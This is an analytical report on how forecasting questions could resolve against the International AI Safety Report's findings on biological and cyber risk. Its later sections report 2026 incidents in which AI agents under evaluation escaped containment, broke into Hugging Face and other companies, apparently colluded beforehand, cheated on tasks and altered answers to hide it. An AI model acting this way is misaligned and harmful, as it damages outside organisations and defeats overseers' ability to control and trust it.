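The February biology box pairs a claim with a doubt: AI matches experts on many tests, but "substantial uncertainty remains" about what that means in practice. This need not be a compromise between worried and sceptical reviewers, though it looks like one, because Bengio and Casper also hedge when they write or speak for themselves. In his signed note on o3 in January 2025, Bengio reported that the model beat many human experts on some tests, then added that there was no public information about its real-world capabilities. On the podcast, Casper described the models of 2025 as starting to "maybe potentially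 kind of cross capability thresholds", which is more hedging than the edition contains. The pairing also fits the evidence, which included plenty of scores for models on written tests but very few for novices.

Another possible sign is that the most prominent sentence on novices reports what developers concluded, rather than what AI does. Cautious writers do attribute claims they would rather not make themselves. But the developers ran the tests and chose the safeguards, so the decision could only be attributed to them. Writers who wanted to avoid making claims themselves would also have named Anthropic when they reported the results of its own trial of Claude Opus 4. That sentence leaves the company's name out, and only the asterisk beside the reference number shows that the source was a developer.

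The wording "Some experts argue" is harder to attribute to evidence alone, since no new study explains why the writers stopped saying in their own voice that novices face barriers. It seems someone no longer wanted to make that claim directly, perhaps a reviewer, one of the new lead writers, or a writer impressed by how well o3 could troubleshoot virology experiments.

The February report gives the views of both camps, attributing each to "some experts", whereas a search for consensus usually produces a bland sentence that both can accept. The UK's procedures call for this approach, saying that reports should state where experts agree and acknowledge where and why they don't. But "some experts" doesn't indicate how many are on each side.

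The best evidence that the formal process softened a claim comes from October. The Key Update said that AI "could soon assist" people to develop biological weapons. In an opinion piece for a news site the same day, Bengio, who chairs the report, and its two lead writers wrote that advanced models "could now assist" in developing them. However, opinion pieces are worded more loosely, and a summary line in the Key Update is also stronger than the sentence quoted here. Review may have changed "now" to "soon", but the opinion piece also included the caveat that the companies had not proved their models posed a risk.

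### Too cautious or too alarmed?

Published criticism of the Report's balance is surprisingly scarce. The closest example is an outside assessment of the project by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), published after the Interim Report, which credited the project with having "accomplished a great deal in a short time". Carnegie's paper included a note that its many authors did not all agree with every point. Most of the public argument is about AI risk in general, but both sides could make obvious complaints about the Report.

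People who think the Report is too alarmed could point to its Chair, Bengio, who has warned since the launch of ChatGPT that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called such concerns "complete B.S." Under the procedures, Bengio picks the writers and senior advisers, settles disputes and controls the final wording, so a sceptic has reason to wonder whether making the Report independent of governments has just made it dependent on him. The second edition also covers only emerging risks, so it leaves out many of the harms that critics of AI doom consider more pressing.

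Bengio picked some people who do not share his fears. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who are well known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do, worked on both editions, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. The text is also restrained about Bengio's greatest worry, that AI will escape human control. In the February executive summary, the writers state flatly that current systems lack the capabilities to do so.

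The opposite complaint is that the Report's design makes it late, because its writers have to wait for other people to publish. Bengio and colleagues concede much of this in describing an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. The Report calls the evidence on uplift "mixed" and asks for larger studies, which will do little to reassure someone who thinks waiting is the bigger mistake.

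A bolder Report would have to go beyond the published research, and would then be one more expert opinion. The second edition tries to avoid this problem by using forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD to discuss what nobody has yet observed. But those cover general AI progress up to 2030 and don't estimate how likely a novice with a chatbot is to succeed in making a weapon.

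## Do the summary, the section text and the Chair say the same thing?

The short and long versions of a finding sometimes differ, so two people can quote the same publication accurately and reach opposite answers about whether AI already helps attackers. Naming the Chair as the source doesn't identify a single text either. Yoshua Bengio, the Chair, has discussed these risks in forewords, press releases, articles and interviews, and none of the four publications contains a document called the Chair's summary.

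### October 2025: "are uplifting" or "could soon assist"?

The risk chapter of the October Key Update opens with a key information box, where Bengio wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats" while also strengthening defences. In the section text that follows, he wrote that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", which puts the biological help in the future rather than the present.

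The two are consistent if the box uses "uplifting" loosely. Elsewhere in the series, uplift is a comparison between people who have AI and people who don't. In the box, the word is applied to a threat, which can't be tested in a trial. The next sentence of the box also claims much less. It says leading models help with "various tasks relevant to assisting in the creation of biological weapons", a description that a good biology textbook might also meet. On this reading, models already help with related tasks and may soon help with the weapon itself. But a resolver who reads the box this way has to set aside its opening sentence, which is the one most people will remember.

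The cyber half of the claim has the same weakness. The support for it in the box is a prediction by national authorities that AI will make cybercrime more accessible and effective in the coming years. Someone could resolve the cyber effect question as Yes based on the opening sentence, even though the support that follows is a forecast.

The highlights page at the front of the Key Update does not repeat the claim about uplift. Its news about biology is that developers had added safeguards "as a precautionary measure", and it includes no finding about cyberattacks. A conclusion that AI was already raising the biological threat would have been the biggest news in the publication and would surely have appeared on that page. The sentence in the box therefore looks more like careless drafting than a deliberate conclusion.

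The conflict may not affect the biology question, since neither sentence mentions novices or compares AI with the internet. But a slightly different question, such as whether the Report will state that AI is increasing the biological threat, would resolve Yes based on the box and probably No based on the section text.

### What did the AI system find 77% of?

The February 2026 edition gives the result from the AI Cyber Challenge in three versions. In the section text, Bengio and colleagues wrote that an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities "introduced by the competition organisers", along with some unintentional ones. The box has 77% of "vulnerabilities in real software", and the executive summary has 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Both shorter versions omit that the organisers planted the vulnerabilities.

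The phrase "real software" is partly right. ARPA-H, a US health research agency involved in the contest, notes in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* that the competing systems could find unplanted flaws in real programs as well as planted ones. According to DARPA, every finalist found at least one unplanted flaw.

But the percentage covers only the planted flaws. DARPA originally counted 70 of them, spread through 54 million lines of code, and anyone can work out a percentage only because the organisers knew that total. Nobody knows how many other flaws the programs contained. Suppose there was one for every 54,000 lines, or 1,000 in all (an invented figure). The finalists found 54 planted flaws and 18 others, so

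$$\frac{54}{70} \approx 77\% \qquad\qquad \frac{54+18}{70+1000} \approx 7\%$$

The executive summary describes the fraction on the right but gives the number from the left. The correct wording was available at the time in Daily Security Review's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a trade news article, which reported that the finalists' systems "collectively" found 77% of the "inserted" vulnerabilities. That wording also avoids the Report's mistake of crediting a single system.

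The press release for the February edition, which AAP carried, repeats the claim that an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major competition but leaves out the 77%. That makes it more accurate than the sentence in the box, which attaches the ranking to the 77% even though the ranking must come from a different contest.

### Shorter is not always stronger

The conflicts described so far in the Report's biology and cyber passages don't support a simple rule, such as distrusting the summaries and resolving forecasts from the section text alone.

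| Publication and subject | Shorter layer | Section text | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, help to novices | Usefulness "remains uncertain" (box) | AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" | Section text |
| October 2025, biological weapons | AI capabilities "are uplifting" threats (box) | AI "could soon assist" | Box |
| February 2026, effect on cyberattacks | Effect on scale and severity "remains uncertain" (box) | AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale" | Section text |
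| February 2026, competition result | Flaws "present in real software" (executive summary) | Flaws "introduced by the competition organisers" | Executive summary |

The section text makes the stronger claim in two of the four cases and the weaker one in the other two. But it has more room for evidence, so a reader can see what a claim is based on.

The short summaries in the February edition also differ from each other. On the page of key developments, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers could not rule out that their models might "meaningfully help" novices to develop biological weapons. The executive summary has only "assist", which makes the claim weaker, though it sounds blunter. A company that can't rule out some help might still have ruled out meaningful help, which is what the biology question is about.

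On cyberattacks, the key developments page attributes the evidence of malicious use to "security analyses by AI companies". The executive summary states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using AI, without mentioning the companies. The executive summary therefore supports a clearer Yes on whether the Report itself accepted the companies' accounts.

### What could "the Chair's summary" mean?

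In diplomacy, the chair of a meeting often issues a "Chair's summary" of it. The closest match by title in this series is the executive summary, which Bengio is responsible for but which belongs to the whole writing team. Bengio's own words appear in several other places, including an interview at the February launch (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) and a statement that Xinhua quoted in July 2026.

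| Text | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Compared with the Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's note, January 2025 | New model may matter; no specific finding | The same | Newer, but inconclusive |
| Bengio's forewords | "New challenges" (October 2025 only) | The same | Weaker |
| Press releases | Developers could not rule out help | Criminals "actively use" AI (February 2026) | Similar, with fewer caveats |
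| Article, October 2025 | AI "could now assist" | Extra test results | Stronger on biology, more detailed on cyber |
| Interview, February 2026 | No specific claim from Bengio | Help to hackers has outgrown defences | Stronger |
| UN panel statement, July 2026 | No guarantee against catastrophe caused by malicious users | Not mentioned separately | Newer, but about another report |

### The Chair's note

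The note exists because OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, after the writers had finished the January 2025 edition but before it came out. Bengio reported that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

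Bengio said the results suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits through inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power to work on each problem. This usually makes a model more expensive to run, but he pointed to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

None of these tested weapons work or hacking. Bengio connected them to those risks by noting that past advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks. He thought the trends behind o3 could have "profound implications" for risk, but added that its abilities might also help people protect themselves against malicious use.

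In the next passage, the most important one for a resolver, Bengio asked people to read the edition's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since the writers finished. He then wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects, and no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new or immediate risks.

The note tells the reader which way to adjust the assessments but not how far. The biology box in the same edition describes AI's practical usefulness to novices as uncertain. The note adds that a better model exists, but that model's usefulness to novices is also uncertain. The note therefore doesn't justify resolving a question as Yes where the edition's finding is "uncertain", although it is a good reason to expect stronger statements later.

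Its wording resembles that of the developers who later "could not rule out" that their models might help novices, but those companies had tested their models for that danger, while Bengio had no relevant results for o3. When test results are close to a danger threshold, a developer may be unable to rule out that its model exceeds it. Someone with no results can't rule that out either, but has no reason to think the model is near the threshold.

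Some of the missing information arrived within months, and it was mixed. OpenAI's o3 beat most specialists on the virology test, but the company still placed the model below its High threshold for biology. A resolver who had treated the note as a finding of serious new danger would have been guessing.

People also confuse the note with the rest of the edition. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* states that o3 "was assessed as part of" the Report, which it describes as the work of 96 experts. The note appears in the same document, before the key findings, but Bengio wrote it, and the other contributors did not take o3 into account in their risk assessments. Neither the October Key Update nor the February edition has a Chair's note, so a question about the note in "the latest edition" would have no text to resolve against.

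### Forewords and press releases

Bengio's forewords are even less useful for resolving a question. In January 2025, he mentioned better test scores in programming and scientific reasoning and growing investment in AI agents, but no finding on biological or cyber risk. In October, he wrote that recent advances "create new challenges" in both areas, without describing any. In February 2026, he mentioned neither area, but called the challenges of rapid progress daunting and wrote that working with so many experts had left him hopeful.

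The ministers' forewords do not reliably describe the contents. In the February edition, India's Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the challenges reviewed, but the edition has no section on it.

Press releases are more specific. For the first edition, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Bengio's research institute Mila, lists cyberattacks and "even the development of biological weapons" as risks from malicious use, but doesn't assess how much AI adds to these dangers. The release also incorrectly says that governments and international bodies nominated all 96 contributors, when they nominated only the advisory panel.

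The Chair's own office issued the later releases. In the October release, which AAP carried, the only claim about weapons is that developers had been unable to "definitively rule out" that their models could assist with them. This release, too, omits the claim that AI is "uplifting" threats, which is another reason to doubt that anyone considered that claim a main finding. It does have a newer figure for the best score on a test of real software engineering problems, which had risen from over 60% to over 70% since the Key Update was finalised.

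PR Newswire's November release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), reports that sophisticated hackers can break safeguards in roughly half of cases with just ten attempts. Someone searching the release for evidence on hacking could easily misread this figure, which is about attacks on AI models. It bears on whether a criminal can get a model to help, but it does not measure how useful that help would be.

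The February release comes closest to summarizing the Report's findings on both subjects. It repeats that testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and it states that criminals actively use AI in cyberattacks. It omits two caveats from the cyber box: AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks is uncertain, and nobody has reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. Its claims are accurate enough, but someone resolving a forecast from the release alone would find less reason to answer No.

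That release also exists in two versions. On 5 February, AAP carried a replacement, still datelined 3 February, that added a link and a quotation from Vaishnaw. The findings were the same in both, but if a later correction changed a finding, two people could cite the same release for different answers.

### Articles and interviews

In their opinion piece on the October Key Update, Bengio and colleagues described progress on virology protocols, biological design tools and cloud laboratories, then introduced the sentence containing "could now assist" with "in other words". The Key Update contains the same evidence, so their stronger wording was not based on anything new.

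On cyber, the article adds two figures that are not in the Key Update's cyber passage. It reports that the best models' success rate at producing a working exploit for a real software flaw in a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. It also reports that the number of confirmed, previously unknown flaws discovered by a model rose from seven for GPT-4.1 to 22 for GPT-5. Both figures measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws, so they can't be used to answer the cyber effect question, which is about real attacks.

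In the February interview, Bengio went further than the Report in a different way. According to Transformer, he said that AI's ability to aid hackers had increased far faster than the ability to detect and block such use, and gave the example of attacks in late 2025 that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In the cyber section of the February edition, Bengio and colleagues describe weaknesses in the safeguards but do not compare the two rates of progress. The remark is a reporter's paraphrase, so a resolver has no exact wording to examine.

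The reporter says Bengio made two other remarks as a researcher, not as Chair. One is about the prospects for an international agreement, and the other is about whether researchers will learn to align AI with human intentions in time. The remark about hackers has no such label, so he was presumably speaking as Chair. Bengio also mentioned concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year". He was referring to models that deceive, cheat and notice when people are testing them, so the quote is not evidence about weapons.

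Even a careful article can make a finding sound stronger by paraphrasing it. Transformer's article on the edition says AI's scientific advances have heightened "the threat of new biological weapons", while the edition itself says they have heightened "concerns about misuse". Concern can rise because people have run better tests, even if the threat has stayed the same.

In July 2026, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He made the statement, quoted by Xinhua, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel and was talking about that panel's report. It sounds more alarming than the February edition, but he was saying that harm can't be ruled out, not reporting a measured effect. A forecast question that names only "the Chair" could unintentionally include this statement.

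### The disclaimer

The January and October 2025 publications carry the same disclaimer, which states that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. It adds that the Chair "has ultimate responsibility" for the report and oversaw its development from beginning to end. The February 2026 edition keeps the statement about responsibility but says the Report "does not necessarily represent" the Chair's views.

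As Chair, Bengio is responsible for the whole report, but he may not agree with all of it. The UK government (2025) commissioned him to synthesize existing research, even where he would have put the danger higher or lower himself.

Taken literally, the 2025 wording was too strong. The January edition includes the Chair's note, in which Bengio describes his own past beliefs about AI's limits, so at least part of the document did represent his views. With "necessarily" added, the wording allows for Bengio agreeing with some sentences, but readers still shouldn't assume he agrees with any particular one. The change may just be a tidier legal phrase, and it doesn't show that Bengio had come to agree more with the text.

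Both versions rule out using the Report as a statement of Bengio's opinion. His interviews can't stand in for the Report either, because they are not part of it and don't go through the expert review that a draft edition does. His statements are good evidence of what he thinks, and occasionally of what has happened since the writers stopped work. They help less with the biology question, because in the strongest of them he says that AI "could now assist" in developing biological weapons, without mentioning novices or the internet.

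## How old is the evidence in each publication, and what counts as the latest statement?

The International AI Safety Report's most recent statement on either risk is in its February 2026 edition. By early December 2026, the evidence behind it was a year old. During that year, several companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. These disclosures came too late for the edition to include.

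### Cut-off dates and lags

| Publication | Cut-off date | Published | Lag | Age of evidence on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days | 2 years |
| October 2025 Key Update | None found | 15 October 2025 | Unknown | Over 13 months |
| November 2025 Key Update | None found | 25 November 2025 | Unknown | Over a year |
| February 2026 edition | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 65 days | A year |

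The two known cut-off dates mean slightly different things. Writing of the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, so evidence collection may have ended earlier. The second edition uses evidence "published before December 2025", but editing could continue after that. Key Updates are shorter but still lag behind the evidence. For example, the October press release gave a higher score on a software test than the Key Update it announced.

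Anthropic's account of an intrusion that was 80–90% automated came out in November 2025, at most a few weeks before the cut-off for the February edition, which included it. The large laboratory trial of novices came out 80 days after the cut-off. Its participants did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, but the results can't affect the report's wording until the third edition, if there is one.

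The longer delay comes after publication, because an edition remains the latest full assessment until the next one replaces it. By the time the second edition came out, the evidence in the first was 14 months old. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study of how long a software task leading AI systems can complete. That length has been doubling every four to seven months. With a doubling time of $d$ months, it grows over $m$ months by a factor of

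$$2^{m/d}$$

That is a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 over two months, which few readers would notice, and a factor of 4 to 11 over 14 months.

Software tasks are only a rough guide to hacking, but scores have also risen quickly on CyberGym, one of the four hacking benchmarks charted in the February edition. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real programs. According to the UN panel, the best models of 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

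### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. It also reported that OpenAI's agents had secretly cooperated before the attack.

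Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

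*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, said that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks", escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, and altered their answers to hide it. The passage names no company, but the description fits OpenAI's incident much better than Anthropic's four.

### Do the break-ins meet the February description?

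In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues worded their claim about autonomous attacks in two ways. They wrote in the key information box that "fully autonomous end-to-end attacks" had not been reported, and in the section text that there were no reports of AI systems carrying out a real attack from end to end. Neither sentence requires a human attacker, and in the second the AI system conducts the attack.

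The agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. No human attacker directed them, which seems to make the attack more autonomous. It is harder to tell whether they carried out every stage in the edition's diagram of an attack, which runs from reconnaissance to achieving the attackers' objectives. The newsletter and Bengio's speech establish that agents got out and launched attacks, but a resolver would need OpenAI's own incident report to check each stage.

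The best argument against counting the break-ins is that the February sentences come from a chapter on malicious use, in a section that opens with AI helping "malicious actors". Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic was acting maliciously. Anthropic's incidents are closer to an ordinary attack in one respect, because the models were taking cybersecurity tests and so were meant to attack, though the testers did not intend the targets to be real. If Bengio's account describes the OpenAI incident, the agents there attacked in order to cheat at something else.

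The Hugging Face breach probably fits the wording of the February sentences, provided that the agents did complete every stage, but it fits the subject of the cyber section less well. A third edition could reasonably discuss the breach in the separate section on loss of control and leave the cyber section's claim about attackers almost unchanged. Someone who searched only the cyber section would then miss the most relevant passage.

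The February sentences describe what people had reported by the end of November 2025, about eight months before the break-ins became public, so the break-ins don't make them wrong. But "have not been reported" sounds current whenever someone reads it. The autonomous attack question also depends on what the Report will state, so a break-in can't settle it until the Report describes it.

### Publications since February 2026

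As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of a third Key Update or an announced third edition, so there is no newer statement on biological weapons or cyberattacks to quote. The Australian government hosts a copy of the November Key Update by Bengio and colleagues on a page last updated on 1 June 2026, which still describes it as "the second of 2 key updates" since January 2025.

This gap is longer than the 2025 schedule would suggest. The two Key Updates came 259 and 300 days after the first edition. The same intervals counted from 3 February 2026 end on 20 October and 30 November, and both dates have passed.

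The break-ins look like the kind of event Key Updates were meant to cover. In October 2025, the press release carried by AAP promised "shorter, focused reports on critical developments". The UN panel now publishes its own short briefs and takes up some of Bengio's time, which may explain the gap, but that is a guess.

If a third edition comes out in early 2027, about two months after its cut-off date, that date will fall around the end of 2026. This is well after the summer's break-ins, so the edition could cover them.

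### When a later publication is silent

The October wording on attackers' use of AI still stood in December 2025. The November Key Update is about safeguards, and Bengio introduced it as an update to the 2025 Report that assesses new developments. A Key Update adds to the existing assessment, so any finding it doesn't address remains in force.

How much silence reveals about the writers' views depends on whether they would have mentioned a change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they have changed their minds about a risk since the last publication. Let $r$ be the chance that the new publication would mention such a change, and assume that it is silent if nothing has changed. After a silent publication, the chance that they have changed their minds is

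$$\frac{0.2\,(1-r)}{0.2\,(1-r) + 0.8}$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance starts at 20%. If $r$ is 90% for a Key Update on capabilities and risks, the chance falls to about 2%. If $r$ is 10% for one on safeguards, it falls only to 18%. October's statements therefore still stand, but the fact that the November update didn't mention the subject does not confirm them.

For a new edition, however, the writers reassess the subject. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues said that changes in AI and in researchers' understanding of it had warranted "a revised assessment". The January 2025 claim that AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" does not reappear in the new biology section, so it is not part of the current assessment. But the writers did not say it was false, so a resolver shouldn't treat the omission as a denial.

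This applies only to subjects that the new edition covers. The second edition has a narrower scope that excludes copyright and privacy, so it neither repeats nor replaces the first edition's findings on them.

The writers have had no publication since July 2026 in which to correct what they wrote in February, so their silence about the break-ins is not evidence that they still stand by it.

### Is the UN panel the same authority?

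The UN panel's July report is not a later statement from the same source, because the panel is a separate institution, although Bengio co-chairs it. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio shares the chair of the panel but has the final say over the International AI Safety Report. The UN report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point.

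Apart from Bengio, only two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, appear among the February edition's writers and senior advisers. The panel has two American members, but the February edition's list of countries does not include the United States.

Each body treats the other as separate. Bengio and colleagues wrote that their edition aims to complement the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel cites the February edition as it would any other publication, and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. Some of the panel's later statements therefore repeat the February edition. For example, the July report cites the February edition and one other work for its warning that criminals could use open models to generate sophisticated malware.

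On biological misuse, the July report says studies show that AI "is progressively lowering the expertise threshold for developing and deploying bioengineered ...", which sounds firmer than anything about novices in the February box. No reference number follows, so a reader can't tell which studies these are. The sentence appears in a list of areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", and it also describes the actual extent of the risk as poorly understood. It lacks the comparison with the internet alone that the biology question requires.

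The UN panel's mandate limits what it can add later. The General Assembly confined the panel's work to the non-military domain, which the panel takes to exclude military-related malicious uses of biology and chemistry. If its next report doesn't mention states' weapons programmes, that will be because of the mandate.

The July report has more new evidence on cyberattacks, most of it about Anthropic's Mythos model. Within weeks of testing, preview models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but that is too low, because the increase is about 1,300% even from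 30 a month.

These results show skill at finding flaws, which Mozilla used for defence. On real attacks, the panel says only that criminals "have been documented using AI systems to assist in cyberattacks", not how much the AI helped. Its 84% figure is the highest rate at which attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands, so it measures attacks on AI systems rather than AI help to attackers.

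The latest sources in the July report date from May 2026, one to two months before publication, and the report came out before the break-ins became public.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered the OpenAI incident in its first thematic brief, released on 21 September as an advance unedited version. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes how agents under evaluation breached Hugging Face's systems. The panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The brief compares the incident with wider research on AI control and discusses safeguards from fields such as aviation and medicine. It does not predict a severe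 loss of control.

The UN brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts by itself. The February edition uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Hugging Face incident could be an example under the UN's definition but probably not under the February one, because someone stopped it. A resolver who treated the brief as an update to the February edition would be mixing two meanings of the term.

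The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The panel has also named subjects for further briefs, including child safety, the environment and financial markets. The list doesn't include biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the panel says the list isn't complete.

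## Should a question resolve on the first statement, the latest one or the Chair's?

Most questions about the International AI Safety Report work best if they name one edition, one part of it and the wording that counts toward resolution. Resolving on the first statement, the latest one or the Chair's suits narrower purposes and leaves the resolver more to decide.

No public forecasting question appears to name the Report, so the test questions and the model question below were written for this report. The closest real example is *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. It depends on a different annual publication, the State of AI Report, which makes ten predictions each year and grades them the next. The question's creator promised to "strictly abide by their own ruling", meaning the State of AI Report's grades. The International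 AI Safety Report gives findings rather than grades, so somebody has to turn them into a Yes or a No.

### Is the question about the words or the world?

Metaculus, a forecasting site, distinguishes two kinds of question in its rules. Some resolve on what a particular organisation or person does or says, such as the Electoral College's count of a candidate's votes. For others, "we are interested only in the actual truth", and a source such as the official US count of Covid deaths is accepted as an approximation. Metaculus admits that it is often unclear which kind the question's author intended.

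Taken literally, the test questions ask only what the Report will state. If an edition states that AI helps novices and later studies find that it doesn't, the answer is still Yes. But someone who looks up the odds on the biology question probably wants to know whether AI helps novices, so they will care a great deal if the Report later softens the claim.

Most of the disagreement about the rules comes from this difference. When a question names an institution, platforms tend to follow the question's literal wording. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings on the prediction market Polymarket, describes a market on a US recession in 2025. Its resolution depended on whether the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, publicly announced one. Meeting another definition of a recession did not count.

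### The first statement

> The question resolves Yes or No based on the first publication in the series that addresses the subject after the question opens. Later publications do not change the result.

Resolving on the first statement is quick and final, which is why exchanges use this rule for economic figures that statisticians later revise. Kalshi, an American exchange, settles bets on annual US growth on the government's advance estimate, the earliest of several. Under its terms, *GDPYEAR*, the contract expires at 8:35 in the morning, and revisions "to the Underlying [the estimate] made after Expiration will not be accounted for".

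Suppose the government first reports growth of 2.5% and later revises it to 2.9%. A contract that pays out on growth above 2.7% settles as No on the first figure and stays No after the revision. Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2026* likewise uses the "first-published" figure, and Kalshi reuses its own wording in a contract on quarterly growth. Kalshi's *POLITICALECONOMICEVENTS* applies the same clause to announcements, which are more like the Report than a growth rate is.

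Even professionals can mix up the versions. Kalshi's annual growth contract gives an example of where to find the figure, but the address is for the second estimate, not the advance one. Kalshi describes these instructions as non-binding, so the mistake does no harm there. In a question about the Report, a wrong link might be the only clue to which publication the question writer meant.

The main objection to using the first statement is that the resolution stands even if a later edition drops the claim. A resolver who relied on the January 2025 sentence about AI "helping novices" would have closed the biology question as Yes, and it would have stayed that way even though the next edition left the sentence out.

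The answer also depends on when the question opens. A question that opened in January 2025, before the first edition came out, would resolve on that edition. One that opened in March would resolve on the October Key Update, where Bengio wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting" cyber threats. The cyber effect question resolves No on the January text and is at least arguable on the October text, so two identically worded questions that opened two months apart could resolve differently.

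The comparison with growth figures is also weaker than it looks, because a new edition is more like next year's growth figure than a revision of last year's. A revision measures the same year again with better data, while a new edition assesses AI a year later, when the systems have changed. Kalshi's clause is a good precedent for ignoring corrections to an edition, but not for ignoring the next edition.

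Many people would read "Will the Report state..." in yet another way, so that any qualifying sentence before the deadline makes the answer Yes. That version can only ever move towards Yes. The four publications have about 20 layers between them. If each had a 5% chance of containing one loosely worded sentence, independently of the rest (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

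The question would then mostly measure how carefully the writers edit.

### The latest statement

> On a fixed date, the resolver takes the most recent edition or Key Update that addresses the subject and applies its wording.

This rule uses the most evidence. A resolver who stopped at the January 2025 edition would miss every study and incident of 2025, including the trial of Claude Opus 4 and the largely automated intrusion that Anthropic reported in November. Polymarket's rulings also tend to favor later data. When a market doesn't specify preliminary or final data, Polymarket Guide reports "a general preference toward using official and final data". A market on large earthquakes stays open for another 24 hours after a qualifying earthquake in case the US Geological Survey revises the magnitude.

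But a forecaster has to predict publication dates as well as findings. A question that opened in March 2026 and closes on 31 December will resolve on the February edition if nothing new is published before it closes, and everyone could read that edition when the question opened. Metaculus had a similar problem with a question on whether Facebook would add a feature to explain its news feed. The question's writer didn't know that Facebook had already done so, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

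Someone must also judge whether a statement "addresses the subject". The November 2025 Key Update on safeguards mentioned biological weapons only to explain why developers had added protections. If that counts, the latest statement on 31 December 2025 was that testing "could not rule out" misuse; otherwise it was October's "could soon assist". A question writer can avoid the problem by counting only full editions, but then the answer may be a year out of date.

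On Polymarket, whether the first or the latest statement counts can depend on how soon someone proposes a result. According to Polymarket Guide, if a user proposes a result when enough valid evidence exists, contradictory evidence that emerges later doesn't undo it. If nobody has proposed a result before that evidence emerges, voters have to weigh all of the evidence. A user who acted promptly could therefore have secured a Yes on the biology question in early 2025. If nobody had proposed a result for a year, voters would have had to consider the February edition as well.

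### The Chair's statement

> The resolver goes by the most recent statement on the subject that Yoshua Bengio has signed or made publicly by the closing date.

Bengio responds to events much faster than the Report does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By 21 September, Bengio had said in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Report has not yet covered the incident. It is also easier to get one person to explain an unclear remark than to get an explanation of a text that 30 people wrote.

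The objection to using the Chair's statements is that they are one person's view, which the Report's own disclaimer separates from the Report. Bengio also speaks in other roles, and made both the September remark and the warning about malicious users that Xinhua quoted in July as co-chair of the UN panel. A rule that counts only what Bengio says as Chair of the Report would exclude both and might leave very little to resolve on. Bengio's quotation in the press release for the February edition, carried by AAP, describes "significant leaps in model capabilities, but also in their potential risks", without mentioning biology or cyberattacks.

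For markets on what somebody says in an interview, Polymarket Guide requires the recording itself: "Summaries or third-party reporting are not acceptable resolution sources." Bengio's February remark that AI's help to hackers had outgrown the defences would not count by that standard, because Transformer published only a paraphrase.

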